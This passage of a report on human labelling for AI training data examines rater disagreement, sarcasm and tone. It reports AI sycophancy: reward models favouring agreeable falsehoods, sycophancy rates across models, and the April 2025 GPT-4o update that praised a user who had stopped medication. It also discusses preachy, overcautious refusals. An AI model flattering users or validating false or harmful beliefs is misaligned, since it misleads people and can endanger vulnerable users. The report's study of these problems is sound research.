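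Most of this evidence comes from the United States. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analysed several safety datasets, some of them international. The researchers first estimated how much labelers differed, then added cultural region or demographics to their statistical model to see how much of the variation each explained. Both usually helped predict ratings, so a dataset with only American labelers may understate how much group membership matters worldwide.

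### Refusing and helping in the same verdict

Labelers can also disagree about a pair of responses even when they agree about everything they see. Li and colleagues list the PluriHarms prompts that divided people most, and one is a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A nurse making a hospital ward safer needs this information, but a person in crisis could use it to hurt themselves.

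Suppose response A declines and gives the number of a helpline, while response B summarises the research and mentions no help. Every labeler agrees that B is more helpful, by 2 points on some scale, and that A is safer, by 3 points. Each then has to weigh one against the other:

preference for B = w × 2 − (1 − w) × 3

Here w is the weight the labeler puts on helpfulness, from 0 to 1. A labeler with a weight of 0.5 prefers A by half a point, and one with a weight of 0.7 prefers B by half a point. If the labelers divide equally between these two weights, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A and B the same score, which doesn't show that everyone found B more helpful and A safer. If the next group of labelers makes the same judgments of helpfulness and safety but cares more about helpfulness, their labels will train the model to answer.

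Anthropic kept the two judgments apart by collecting them in separate tasks. OpenAssistant's volunteers worked from the idea of informed consent. Kilcher and colleagues explain that assistants should warn users about dangerous activities, and discourage or deny requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, rather than refuse whole categories of request. A better response can also ease the conflict, for example one that discusses the research in terms of prevention and says where to find help. Many labelers would probably prefer it to both A and B, but they can choose it only if the model has written it.

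### What automatic tools pick up

Kilcher and colleagues compared the volunteers' tags with scores from Detoxify, an open-source detector that scores text for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, sexually explicit content and attacks on identity. Across 115,153 messages in five languages, the volunteers' tags for hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate messages each correlated with at least one Detoxify score.

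The detector was a poor guide to which messages moderators would remove, though. In a sample of 74,781 messages, the 3,422 deleted ones averaged 0.65% for identity attack and 1.39% for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.12% and 0.18% for the rest. The deleted messages' averages were several times higher but still very low. Moderators also removed messages for factual errors or bad grammar, and deleting a message removed all the replies below it. None of Detoxify's six scores covers dangerous information, so the polite answer about the boiler would probably pass.

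A detector can also reproduce the views of particular labelers. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector, on their anti-Black posts. Its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in racist beliefs. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this analysis a pilot.

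A developer might want to predict how much people will disagree about a text. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models what share of people would tag a post as hate speech. They calculated disagreement as p × (1 − p), where p is that share, so it is largest when half say yes. On 1,000 posts from the social network Gab, the models' predicted disagreement correlated with the real disagreement at about 0.36 to 0.42, averaged over models of different sizes. A much smaller model trained on human labels reached 0.55.

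Ni and colleagues tested language models on 200 posts where the minority was between a third and a half of the labelers. The best model's estimate of p was off by 0.17 on average, whereas answering "half" every time would never have been off by more than 0.167. The researchers didn't tell the models that every post was contested, but they were partly testing whether the models could recognise contested posts.

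On contested items from hate speech, emotion and helpfulness data, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did better than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of 40 hate speech and emotion items, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guideline the same way. The gap was small on hate speech alone. The reasoning models had an average error of 0.222, compared with 0.207 for the ordinary models when they reasoned step by step and 0.233 when they didn't.

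Newer models had similar trouble with particular groups. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups find Reddit comments. Two people aged 18 to 24 gave the comment "Still not as scary as autism" the top rating of 5, while most of those aged 45 and over gave it a 1. Without human ratings to correct them, GPT-5.2's estimates were off by at least 14 percentage points on average. When the researchers told it to answer as a member of the group, its estimate for people over 50 was off by 28 points. Correcting the estimates with a sample of human ratings cut the average error to about 4 points.

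### One standard, or the judgment of the people affected

Some researchers and developers want safety labels to follow one standard, because a model has to respond in some way to every request and users need to know what to expect. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, accepts a single correct label where the guideline is meant to impose one interpretation, but calls it counterproductive where the aim is to record the range of opinion. A single standard also protects the targets of abuse from labelers who see nothing wrong with the abuse. Sap and colleagues' results imply that counting every opinion equally would make anti-Black posts look milder whenever people with racist beliefs were among the labelers.

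However, even a standard with detailed definitions reflects the point of view of whoever wrote it. Sap and colleagues note that some datasets with such definitions still show bias against African American English.

Goyal and colleagues argue that the people a comment targets should have more say in how it is labelled. Those people bear the consequences, and they may recognise coded insults or friendly uses of a word that outsiders miss. An ordinary majority vote rarely gives them that influence. African Americans were 13.4% of the US population in the figures Goyal and colleagues used. If a developer draws five labelers at random from that population for each comment, about 49% of comments will have no African American labeler, and only about 2% will have an African American majority.

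The difficulty is that people disagree within groups as well as between them. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on labeler disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against assuming that everyone in a group will judge alike. In Goyal and colleagues' study, the LGBTQ and African American groups differed from the control group in opposite directions on insults, and the researchers leave open what to do when groups disagree. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, a model trained on the LGBTQ group's labels did better than one trained on the control group's labels, but one trained on the African American group's labels did worse.

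The case for relying on the judgment of affected groups is strongest for rude wording and hatred, because their experience is evidence of what the words mean. It is much weaker for dangerous information. Gay readers are better placed to judge the poster, but a gas engineer from any group should judge whether the boiler instructions could kill someone. A developer can send the questions about offence and danger to different people only if the form lists them separately.

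## Sarcasm and irony: what was meant and what a reader sees

A hostile message can be worded entirely as praise. "Politicians are so honest it melts my heart" contains no rude word, so a labeler who takes it at face value will find nothing hostile to tag. *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the texts that people recognised as sarcastic but the best software of the time did not.

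Irony here means saying one thing to convey another, often the opposite. Sarcasm is traditionally irony that attacks or mocks something, but *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023) points out that many researchers treat the two as the same.

### How a compliment becomes a complaint

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners understand irony in 1975. People in conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes saying what they believe to be true. If a speaker says something plainly false without trying to deceive anyone, the listener assumes the speaker is still cooperating and looks for another meaning. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

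Suppose a colleague walks in soaked and says "Lovely day for a stroll." Both people know it is raining, so the words don't fit the situation. The listener also knows that people dislike being soaked, so can guess the attitude behind the remark. A flat or drawn-out voice may remove any remaining doubt. Someone in another town who reads the same words in a text message has none of these clues and may well take the remark literally.

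Sarcasm doesn't always mean the opposite of what the words say. Oprea, Wilson and Magdy (2022), in *Should a Chatbot be Sarcastic?*, give the example "This was not the best movie ever", which is sarcastic but literally true of a bad film. Nor is a literally false statement always sarcastic, as "Time is money" shows. They prefer Akira Utsumi's theory, in which a sarcastic remark alludes to a failed expectation, is insincere in some way, and hints at the speaker's annoyance.

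They tested the theory by generating replies with some of these features missing. In the most sarcastic set, people's sarcasm ratings averaged 2.1 out of 4 for replies with both an insincere statement and an emotional marker such as "Yay!". The average fell to 1.6 without the insincerity and to 1.1 without the marker. Readers seem to rely heavily on an out-of-place "Yay!", which many sarcastic people don't write.

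### One text on its own

*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) includes a sarcastic tweet thanking a writer "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The user who posted it explained that the writer had berated them in front of an audience. Most strangers would take the tweet for fan mail, and careful reading would not have helped a labeler, because nothing in the tweet reveals what happened.

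Missing context can also make sincere remarks look sarcastic. Abu Farha and colleagues asked five native speakers to judge each text. Most of them saw sarcasm in "Well this is awesome news to wake up to!", though its writer was sincere. Most also missed the sarcasm in "Really happy that the weather has stayed like this for the whole weekend", which depends on what the weather was like.

Knowing the author helps too. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy trained a model to predict, from a person's earlier tweets alone, whether a new tweet carried a tag such as #sarcasm. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for a model that read only the new tweet. Some people are habitually sarcastic, and their followers know it. On another set of tweets, labelled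 by outsiders, the method using earlier tweets scored only 0.48, as one would expect if the outsiders didn't know the people tweeting.

A transcript of a spoken conversation also leaves out the voice. *ParaS2S* (2025), a test for spoken assistants, uses requests that read as friendly but could be sarcastic when spoken. One example is "Wow, you're really on top of things today!"

Labelers can still disagree when they hear and see the speaker. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) describes a collection of 690 scenes from television comedies such as *Friends*. Two labelers watched each scene on video, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.23 for most of the scenes and 0.59 for the rest. Some of the jokes probably require knowing the characters from earlier episodes.

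### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Intended sarcasm is sarcasm the author meant, and perceived sarcasm is sarcasm a reader thinks is there. A labeler who didn't write the text can report only perceived sarcasm.

To compare what was meant with what readers see, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets from their own accounts. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and reworded it plainly. After quality checks, the iSarcasm dataset had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. Three outsiders then judged each tweet in the test set, with pairwise kappas of only 0.36 to 0.39. The researchers compared the outsiders' majority verdict with the label given by the tweet's author.

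| | Outsiders: sarcastic | Outsiders: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Author: sarcastic** | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| **Author: not sarcastic** | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| **Total** | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The outsiders missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their authors meant sarcastically, or 30%. They also saw sarcasm in 111 tweets, and the authors of 50 of those (45%) had intended none. Overall, authors and outsiders agreed on 383 of 459 tweets, or 83%, but most of that agreement came from tweets that nobody thought sarcastic. The totals give the agreement expected by chance:

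p_e = (87/459 × 111/459) + (372/459 × 348/459) = 0.046 + 0.614 = 0.66

kappa = (0.834 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660) = 0.51

The 459 tweets are about half of the test set, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the others. But Abu Farha and colleagues got similar results from 1,400 English texts labelled by their own writers. By majority vote, their five labelers missed 39 of the 200 sarcastic texts (about 20%). They called 325 texts sarcastic, of which 164 (50%) were sincere. Kappa between the majority vote and the writers' labels works out at 0.53.

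False alarms would make up a larger share of the tags if sarcasm were rarer. Jang and Frassinelli cite estimates that 8% to 12% of ordinary language is sarcastic, compared with 19% of the tweets in the table. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts were sarcastic and outsiders made mistakes at the same rates as in iSarcasm. They would catch 70 of the sarcastic texts and misread about 121 of the sincere ones, so 63% of the texts they read as sarcastic would be sincere. The true figure may be lower, because labelers told to look for sarcasm probably find more of it than people who are just reading.

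Outsiders' labels also often differ from authors' own tags. Among 407 tweets whose authors had added a tag such as #sarcasm, outsiders who judged the tweets without the tags labelled 217 (53%) as not sarcastic. The share is probably lower for sarcasm in general, since people may add the tag when the words alone wouldn't make the sarcasm clear. A few authors may also have been writing about sarcasm rather than using it.

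Some of the misses in iSarcasm may come from disagreement about what "sarcastic" means. A linguist who sorted the 777 sarcastic tweets found that only 324 were both contrary to the facts and critical of someone the author was addressing. The others included exaggerations and rhetorical questions. One person joked that the worst part of giving up cigarettes was meeting old schoolmates in a vape shop. An outsider could understand that joke and still not call it sarcasm.

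Sarcasm is much easier to identify when people can compare two texts and know that one is sarcastic. When Abu Farha and colleagues showed people a sarcastic text next to its author's plain rewording, the majority picked the sarcastic one in 97% of 200 pairs, and individual labelers were right 82% of the time. Preference labelers see only one version of a prompt, and nobody tells them whether to look for a second meaning.

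### More context, and different thresholds

Jang and Frassinelli built the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus to give readers the situation as well as the words. They asked 188 people to imagine being a friend, or in some cases a colleague, of a man called Steve, and to type what they would say to him in various situations. In one of these, Steve smiles strangely and gives them a watering can for their birthday, though they own no plants. One person wrote, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower", which a reader who didn't know the situation could take as a sincere plan.

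The writers rated how sarcastic their replies were, from 1 to 6, only after finishing all of them, so the question couldn't influence what they wrote. Another 872 people then read the situations and rated the replies. Counting ratings of 4 and above as sarcastic, writers called 31% of replies sarcastic and outsiders called 34%. These totals are close, but the two groups may have called different replies sarcastic. If both groups had labelled replies at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 56% of them.

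Even knowing the situation, the outsiders agreed with each other only moderately. Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly people rank the same items, was 0.46 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. With few raters, W is well above 0 even for random rankings. Each reply had six outsiders in the first round and four in the second, so the two values correspond to average correlations of about 0.35 and 0.41 between pairs of outsiders.

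When Jang and Frassinelli trained three small language models on the replies, all three predicted the outsiders' labels slightly better than the writers' own, with F1 scores of about 0.70 for the outsiders' labels and 0.66 for the writers'. The models had slightly more training data for the outsiders' labels, which may explain part of the gap. But it makes sense that a model reading only the text would learn how a reply sounds more easily than what its writer meant. A reward model trained on labelers' judgments also reads only the text.

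If readers differ consistently, we should be able to predict how a particular person will read a text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to do this. On the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, the best system's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 15.6% of the scale, or about 0.8 points. Always guessing the most frequent rating gave an average error of 23.9%, or 1.2 points.

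Irony was harder to predict. Labelers had marked 18,778 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, as ironic or not. The best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for guessing the most frequent label, and no other entry was significantly better than guessing. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, used a reasoning model without training it on the task, and it got 41.4% wrong.

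Examples of a labeler's past answers improved the winning system's predictions a lot, while demographic information barely helped. That fits the evidence from harm ratings, where people's own standards also mattered more than their demographic group. But every labeler in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show that a developer could predict how a newly hired labeler would read a text.

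Readers can differ consistently in how much evidence they need before they call a text sarcastic. For *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers of Yorùbá, a West African language, labelled 436 texts, most of them from BBC News Yorùbá. The three tagged 31%, 41% and 46% of the texts as sarcastic. A discussion afterwards showed that they had noticed the same signs of sarcasm but set different thresholds for applying the label.

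The totals support that explanation. The strictest labeler tagged 135 texts as sarcastic, the most lenient tagged 200, and they disagreed on 69, so the lenient labeler must have tagged 67 of the disputed texts and the strict labeler only two. (The paper's breakdown of the disagreements doesn't match its totals, but the totals reproduce its kappas.) The lenient labeler therefore tagged all but two of the texts the strict labeler did, and a guideline that fixed the threshold for sarcasm could in principle have removed most of the disagreement.

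iSarcasm found 26 tweets that only their author called sarcastic and 50 that only the outsiders did. If the outsiders had been stricter, they would have wrongly called fewer tweets sarcastic but missed more real sarcasm, and being more lenient would have had the opposite effect.

The kappas in *Yor-Sarc*, from 0.67 to 0.87, are much higher than those between outsiders in iSarcasm. Its labelers had linguistic expertise and had practised on 20 examples and discussed them, and news writing may be easier to interpret than a stranger's tweets. However, Jimoh and colleagues didn't collect the writers' own labels, so their labelers may sometimes have agreed on a reading the writer never intended.

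### "Great, another crash. Best update ever."

Suppose a user types this to an assistant as the first message in a conversation. Most readers will take the praise as a complaint, because few people welcome a crash and "another" suggests that the user had hoped the crashes were over. *ParaS2S* lists a very similar line, "Oh GREAT, another error, just what I needed!!!", as too obvious to be a useful test.

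The labeler judges three replies. The literal reply says it's good that the user is enjoying the update and offers to describe its other new features. The sympathetic reply calls the crashes frustrating, then asks which app is failing and what the user was doing when it crashed. The joking reply says that after ten crashes the next is free, then asks which app it is and offers to get it running.

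| How the labeler reads the prompt | Literal reply | Sympathetic reply | Joking reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annoyed user who needs the app to work | Unhelpful, and rude if it seems to mock the user | Most helpful | Helpful, but perhaps rude to someone already annoyed |
| A user who is joking about a small nuisance | Unhelpful, because it misses the joke | Helpful, but a little heavy | Most helpful, and friendly |
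| A sincere fan of a demolition-derby game whose update added bigger pile-ups | Most helpful | Unhelpful, because nothing is broken | Confusing, and perhaps a sneer at the game |

The user could be a demolition-derby fan, though that's unlikely. Whether the user is annoyed or joking matters more in practice, because two labelers can both recognise the sarcasm and still prefer different replies. If labelers record only which reply is better, a developer can't tell whether they disagreed about the user's mood or about jokes. A summary of the request, as on Project Lily, would help.

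Whether a labeler judges the literal reply toxic also depends on a guess about whether the reply is itself sarcastic. A labeler who thinks the model missed the sarcasm will mark the reply as polite but useless. Another may think the model is answering sarcasm with sarcasm, and tag the same words as rude. Oprea and Magdy could ask a tweet's author whether it was meant sarcastically, but a model's reply has no human author to ask, so the labeler can record only how it comes across. OpenAssistant's "Serious/Humorous" scale wouldn't separate a reply that missed the sarcasm from one that returned it.

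A labeler's background may also affect how they read sarcasm. Abu Farha and colleagues cite earlier work in which age, country and being a native speaker of English influenced how well people understood sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy describe another study, in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled. Indians and Americans disagreed more than people of the same nationality did. A company that hires labelers in one country to judge prompts from another should expect some differences of this kind.

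"Wow, you're really on top of things today!" is probably praise if the model has just given three correct answers, and probably a complaint if it has given three wrong ones. A cheerful thank-you is a good reply to the praise but would be maddening as a reply to the complaint. A labeler who sees only the last message can't tell which reply the user needed.

Misreading a prompt can do more damage when the assistant can act. *Sarc7* (2025), a test of sarcasm in language models, warns that an assistant might carry out a sarcastic command. A user whose coding assistant has just broken a program might type "Perfect, why not delete the rest of it too?" A labeler who takes this literally would reward the model for deleting the files.

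### Evidence from chatbots

Most of the evidence on sarcasm comes from social media posts, with some from television scripts and imagined conversations, and none of these closely resembles a request to a chatbot. People on Twitter write partly to amuse an audience, whereas someone asking a chatbot about a broken app has no audience and may be sarcastic less often or more plainly. The error rates from iSarcasm therefore show that outsiders can misread sarcasm often, but not how often labelers misread prompts.

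Oprea, Wilson and Magdy ran a study closer to preference labelling. They had several programs generate replies to 250 short texts in which Twitter users described something they had done. Participants saw seven replies to each text, rated them for sarcasm, humour, coherence and how specific they were to the text, and picked the one they preferred. They also rated how appropriate it was to reply sarcastically to the text.

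On average, people found sarcasm fairly inappropriate for every kind of text, from very negative to very positive. They were more open to it when the text was a joke and less open when it was about family. In one survey of 750 sets of replies, the preferred reply was clearly sarcastic (at least 3 out of 4) in only 107 cases, or about 14%. People tended to prefer a sarcastic reply only when they also found it funny.

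The sarcastic replies were also bad replies, so people may have been rejecting nonsense rather than sarcasm. To a user who had run out of characters in a tweet, one program answered "Yay! Good job not knowing how to write." People chose DialoGPT, the only program not built to be sarcastic, 44% of the time, and they also rated its replies the most coherent. A current model could write much better jokes. Participants also picked the reply they would personally use, which isn't necessarily the one they would want to receive from a machine. And the study varied the sarcasm in the replies, so it doesn't show how labelers judge replies to a sarcastic prompt.

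Whether users would welcome the joking reply to the crash probably depends on what crashed. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024), office workers wanted more humour from a chatbot for gaming and story writing than for most other uses. They wanted less sociable chatbots when they needed a specific problem solved quickly, and one complained of chatty answers "burying the useful information". So the joke might suit a player whose game has crashed, but a payroll clerk on the last day of the month would probably prefer just the question about which app crashed.

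## Tone: lecturing, flattery and warmth

Suppose a user asks how long the antidepressant sertraline stays in the body. The model answers that most of it is gone within about a week, then adds, "It is important to remember that you should never stop taking sertraline without talking to your doctor." A patient who was about to stop taking the tablets needs that warning, but a pharmacy student revising for an exam will feel told off for something they had no plans to do. The labeler sees the same sentence in either case, so they have to guess who asked and why.

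A response is preachy if it lectures users on how to think or behave when they didn't ask. It is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them instead of being accurate or candid. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) calls sycophancy "inappropriate agreement", where the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment it should have corrected or questioned. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. A response is warm if it is friendly and shows concern for the user, and it can be warm while disagreeing with them.

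Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some studies count agreement with false facts as sycophancy, while others count taking the user's side in a personal conflict. The percentages these studies report are therefore hard to compare.

### What Google's guideline called preachy

In July 2025, Business Insider described internal documents from Mint, a Google project run through Outlier, which hires freelancers to train AI. Under the project's guideline, a response was preachy if it urged users to change their views or behaviour, assumed bad intent, judged them, or promoted an opinion they hadn't asked for. Warning signs included "It is important to remember", "I urge you to" and long explanations of why the model can't answer. The lowest score on the labelers' rating scale was for responses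 that were very preachy or judgmental or that assumed bad intent.

In one sample prompt, the user asked whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich order. The guideline classed a reply that called the comparison inappropriate as preachy. That seems right, because the user was probably joking and could have been answered in one line ("Being homeless, by a long way"). The sertraline warning is harder to judge.

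| Part of the guideline | Does the sertraline warning fit? | What the labeler has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Urges a change of view or behaviour | Only if the user was going to stop | The user's plans |
| Assumes bad intent | Probably not, since stopping a medicine isn't malicious | Whether the model suspected this user of anything |
| Judges the user | Not openly, though "never" may sound like scolding | How the user would hear it |
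| Promotes an unrequested opinion | Unrequested, but closer to standard medical advice than to opinion | Whether the user would want it |
| Contains a listed phrase | Yes | Nothing |

The phrase list is the only test labelers can apply without guessing about the user, but a model can easily avoid phrases like "It is important to remember" and could still be just as condescending. "Stopping suddenly can cause dizziness and nausea, so doctors usually lower the dose in steps" gives much the same warning without the phrase. It is also a better sentence, because it gives the patient a reason and the student a fact that might be on the exam.

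Some tone rules avoid the problem by setting a countable standard. OpenAI's published specification for its models says that refusals should usually be one sentence long and never preachy. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether 16 models followed such rules. GPT-4.1 did well on the refusal rule, while Anthropic's models did poorly because many of their refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgmental. Length is easy to check, but a one-line refusal can seem cold to someone in trouble, and the specification makes exceptions for risky situations.

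### Telling warmth from flattery

Suppose a user who has spent two years on a novel pastes in the first chapter and asks whether to send it to literary agents. The chapter has lively dialogue but opens with four pages of family history.

- **Warm response:** "Two years is a lot of work, and I can see why you want people to read it. The argument between the sisters is very good. I'd cut the first four pages before you send it, though, because an agent may stop before reaching that scene."
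- **Flattering response:** "This is stunning! You have a rare gift, and any agent would be lucky to have you. Send it today!"

Both replies are friendly. The first is warm about the writer's effort but still gives an honest verdict on the chapter, while the second changes the verdict to please the writer. The second reply's praise would be accurate if the chapter really were stunning, so a labeler has to read the chapter to tell whether the praise is flattery.

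A useful test for flattery is whether the response's verdict would change if the user felt differently. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. A labeler who sees only one version of the prompt can't make that comparison. According to *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), most existing measures can show that a model is sycophantic overall but were not designed to detect sycophancy in a single new response.

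People seem to distinguish flattery from warmth. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read conversations between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. In the two studies that used the finished scale, with 586 participants in total, ratings of flattery and eagerness to please had almost no correlation with perceived empathy (0.09 and −0.06) but correlated negatively with trust (−0.26 and −0.34).

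By contrast, chatbots that supported the user's view without questioning it seemed more empathetic, with a correlation of 0.34 in both studies. The design may partly explain this, because the researchers had told the less sycophantic chatbot to challenge the user, and constant challenges can seem cold. Still, a labeler who rates warmth may give a higher score to a response that agrees with the user, even if they would have marked down gushing praise.

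### Two instructions, one response

Cox reported that OpenAI wants responses in Project Lily to be "appropriately warm" but less sycophantic and less human-like. These aims can conflict with each other and with a guideline like Mint's.

Suppose a user writes, "My sister didn't invite me to her wedding, so I'm cutting her off for good. Write the text for me." The response opens with "I'm so sorry, I know exactly how that feels," followed by a short, calm message and a suggestion to wait a day before sending it.

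Under Mint's definition, the suggestion is arguably preachy, because it urges the user to reconsider when they only asked for a text. A labeler told to discourage sycophancy could rate the same suggestion favorably, because without it the model would help with a drastic step and raise no doubts. The opening sentence is warm, but it also implies the model has been left out of a wedding.

The second conflict is easy to fix by rewording, since "That must hurt" is nearly as warm and claims no human experience. Rewording can't fix the first, because the response either questions the plan or it doesn't. The developer has to decide how serious a user's decision must be before the model questions it without being asked. OpenAI's specification contains both demands. Besides its rule on preachy refusals, it includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes.

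An instruction to be supportive can also end up rewarding agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that applied the criteria, and another copy with criteria for the opposite value.

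Across 20 values, the models trained towards the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 percentage points. The researchers chose the first 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a kindly worded instruction can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often it does. The judge was a language model, though a labeler who takes "warm" to mean "on the user's side" could make the same mistake.

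### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people would choose a sycophantic answer over a correct one. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user, a correction without an explanation, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong.

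The preference model (also called a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic response with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

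The 95% figure makes the preference model look worse than it probably was. The correction gave no reasons, and it was compared with the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another preference model. The 45% figure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. On the hardest ones, its preference model may simply have made the same mistake.

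The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so the sycophantic responses didn't flatter them. They chose wrong answers because they found them convincing. This is good evidence that labelers accept persuasive falsehoods, but weaker evidence that people like agreement for its own sake.

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 qualities. They then estimated how each quality affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also helped, but no single quality changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

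Their analysis didn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two by having a language model grade both the user's claim and how far each response supported it. They applied this method to three datasets: HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data), which has choices by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, which has votes by the site's users; and Community Alignment, which has choices by labelers in five countries.

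| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response agreed more with the user | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| "More" minus "less", valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| "More" minus "less", invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, excluding ties. Much of that preference was for responses that agreed with users who were right.

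In Chatbot Arena, unlike the other two datasets, voters strongly favoured responses that supported invalid moral or interpersonal claims. This may be partly because its voters were members of the public using the site, while the other datasets relied on recruited labelers, but the datasets differ in other ways too. The researchers included categories with little more than 100 comparisons, so the +3.4 and −2.3 could be due to chance, though the 23.4-point gap is unlikely to be.

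### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

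OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone (quoted in Willison, 2025). One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Those clicks differ from paid labelers' judgments. A user who clicks thumbs-up usually sees one response, has no guideline and may have a personal stake in the answer. For example, a user told that their business plan is brilliant can click before finding out whether it is. A paid labeler usually compares several responses to a stranger's prompt and follows a guideline, which may include an instruction to mark flattery down. OpenAI blamed the clicks and the other changes, so the episode isn't evidence that paid labelers reward flattery.

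Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI's admission that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off" before release. The company released it anyway because users in trials had responded well. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

A sentence or two in the model's hidden instructions may have contributed to the flattery, in addition to training. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported a hacker's claim to have extracted these instructions. If the texts were genuine, the earlier version told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to "engage warmly yet honestly".

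### Measuring and recognising sycophancy in 2026

How often a model is sycophantic depends heavily on the topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by Willison, reported sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier judged the conversations, partly by checking whether Claude pushed back and kept its position when challenged.

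Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 prompts designed to provoke inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. When the model received a short profile matching the user, the average rate rose by 7 percentage points. The user summaries on Project Lily might likewise make contractors more generous to responses that take the user's side, though the experiment didn't test labelers.

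People can recognise strong flattery when they read it as outsiders. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people stories of conflicts at work or in private life, with AI responses at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Perceived sycophancy rose with the level, most sharply between mild support and open side-taking. Trust peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive levels. Perceived warmth generally peaked at mild support, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the most flattering responses. A labeler who scores warmth in a conversation about such a conflict could therefore reward a response that a sycophancy rule forbids.

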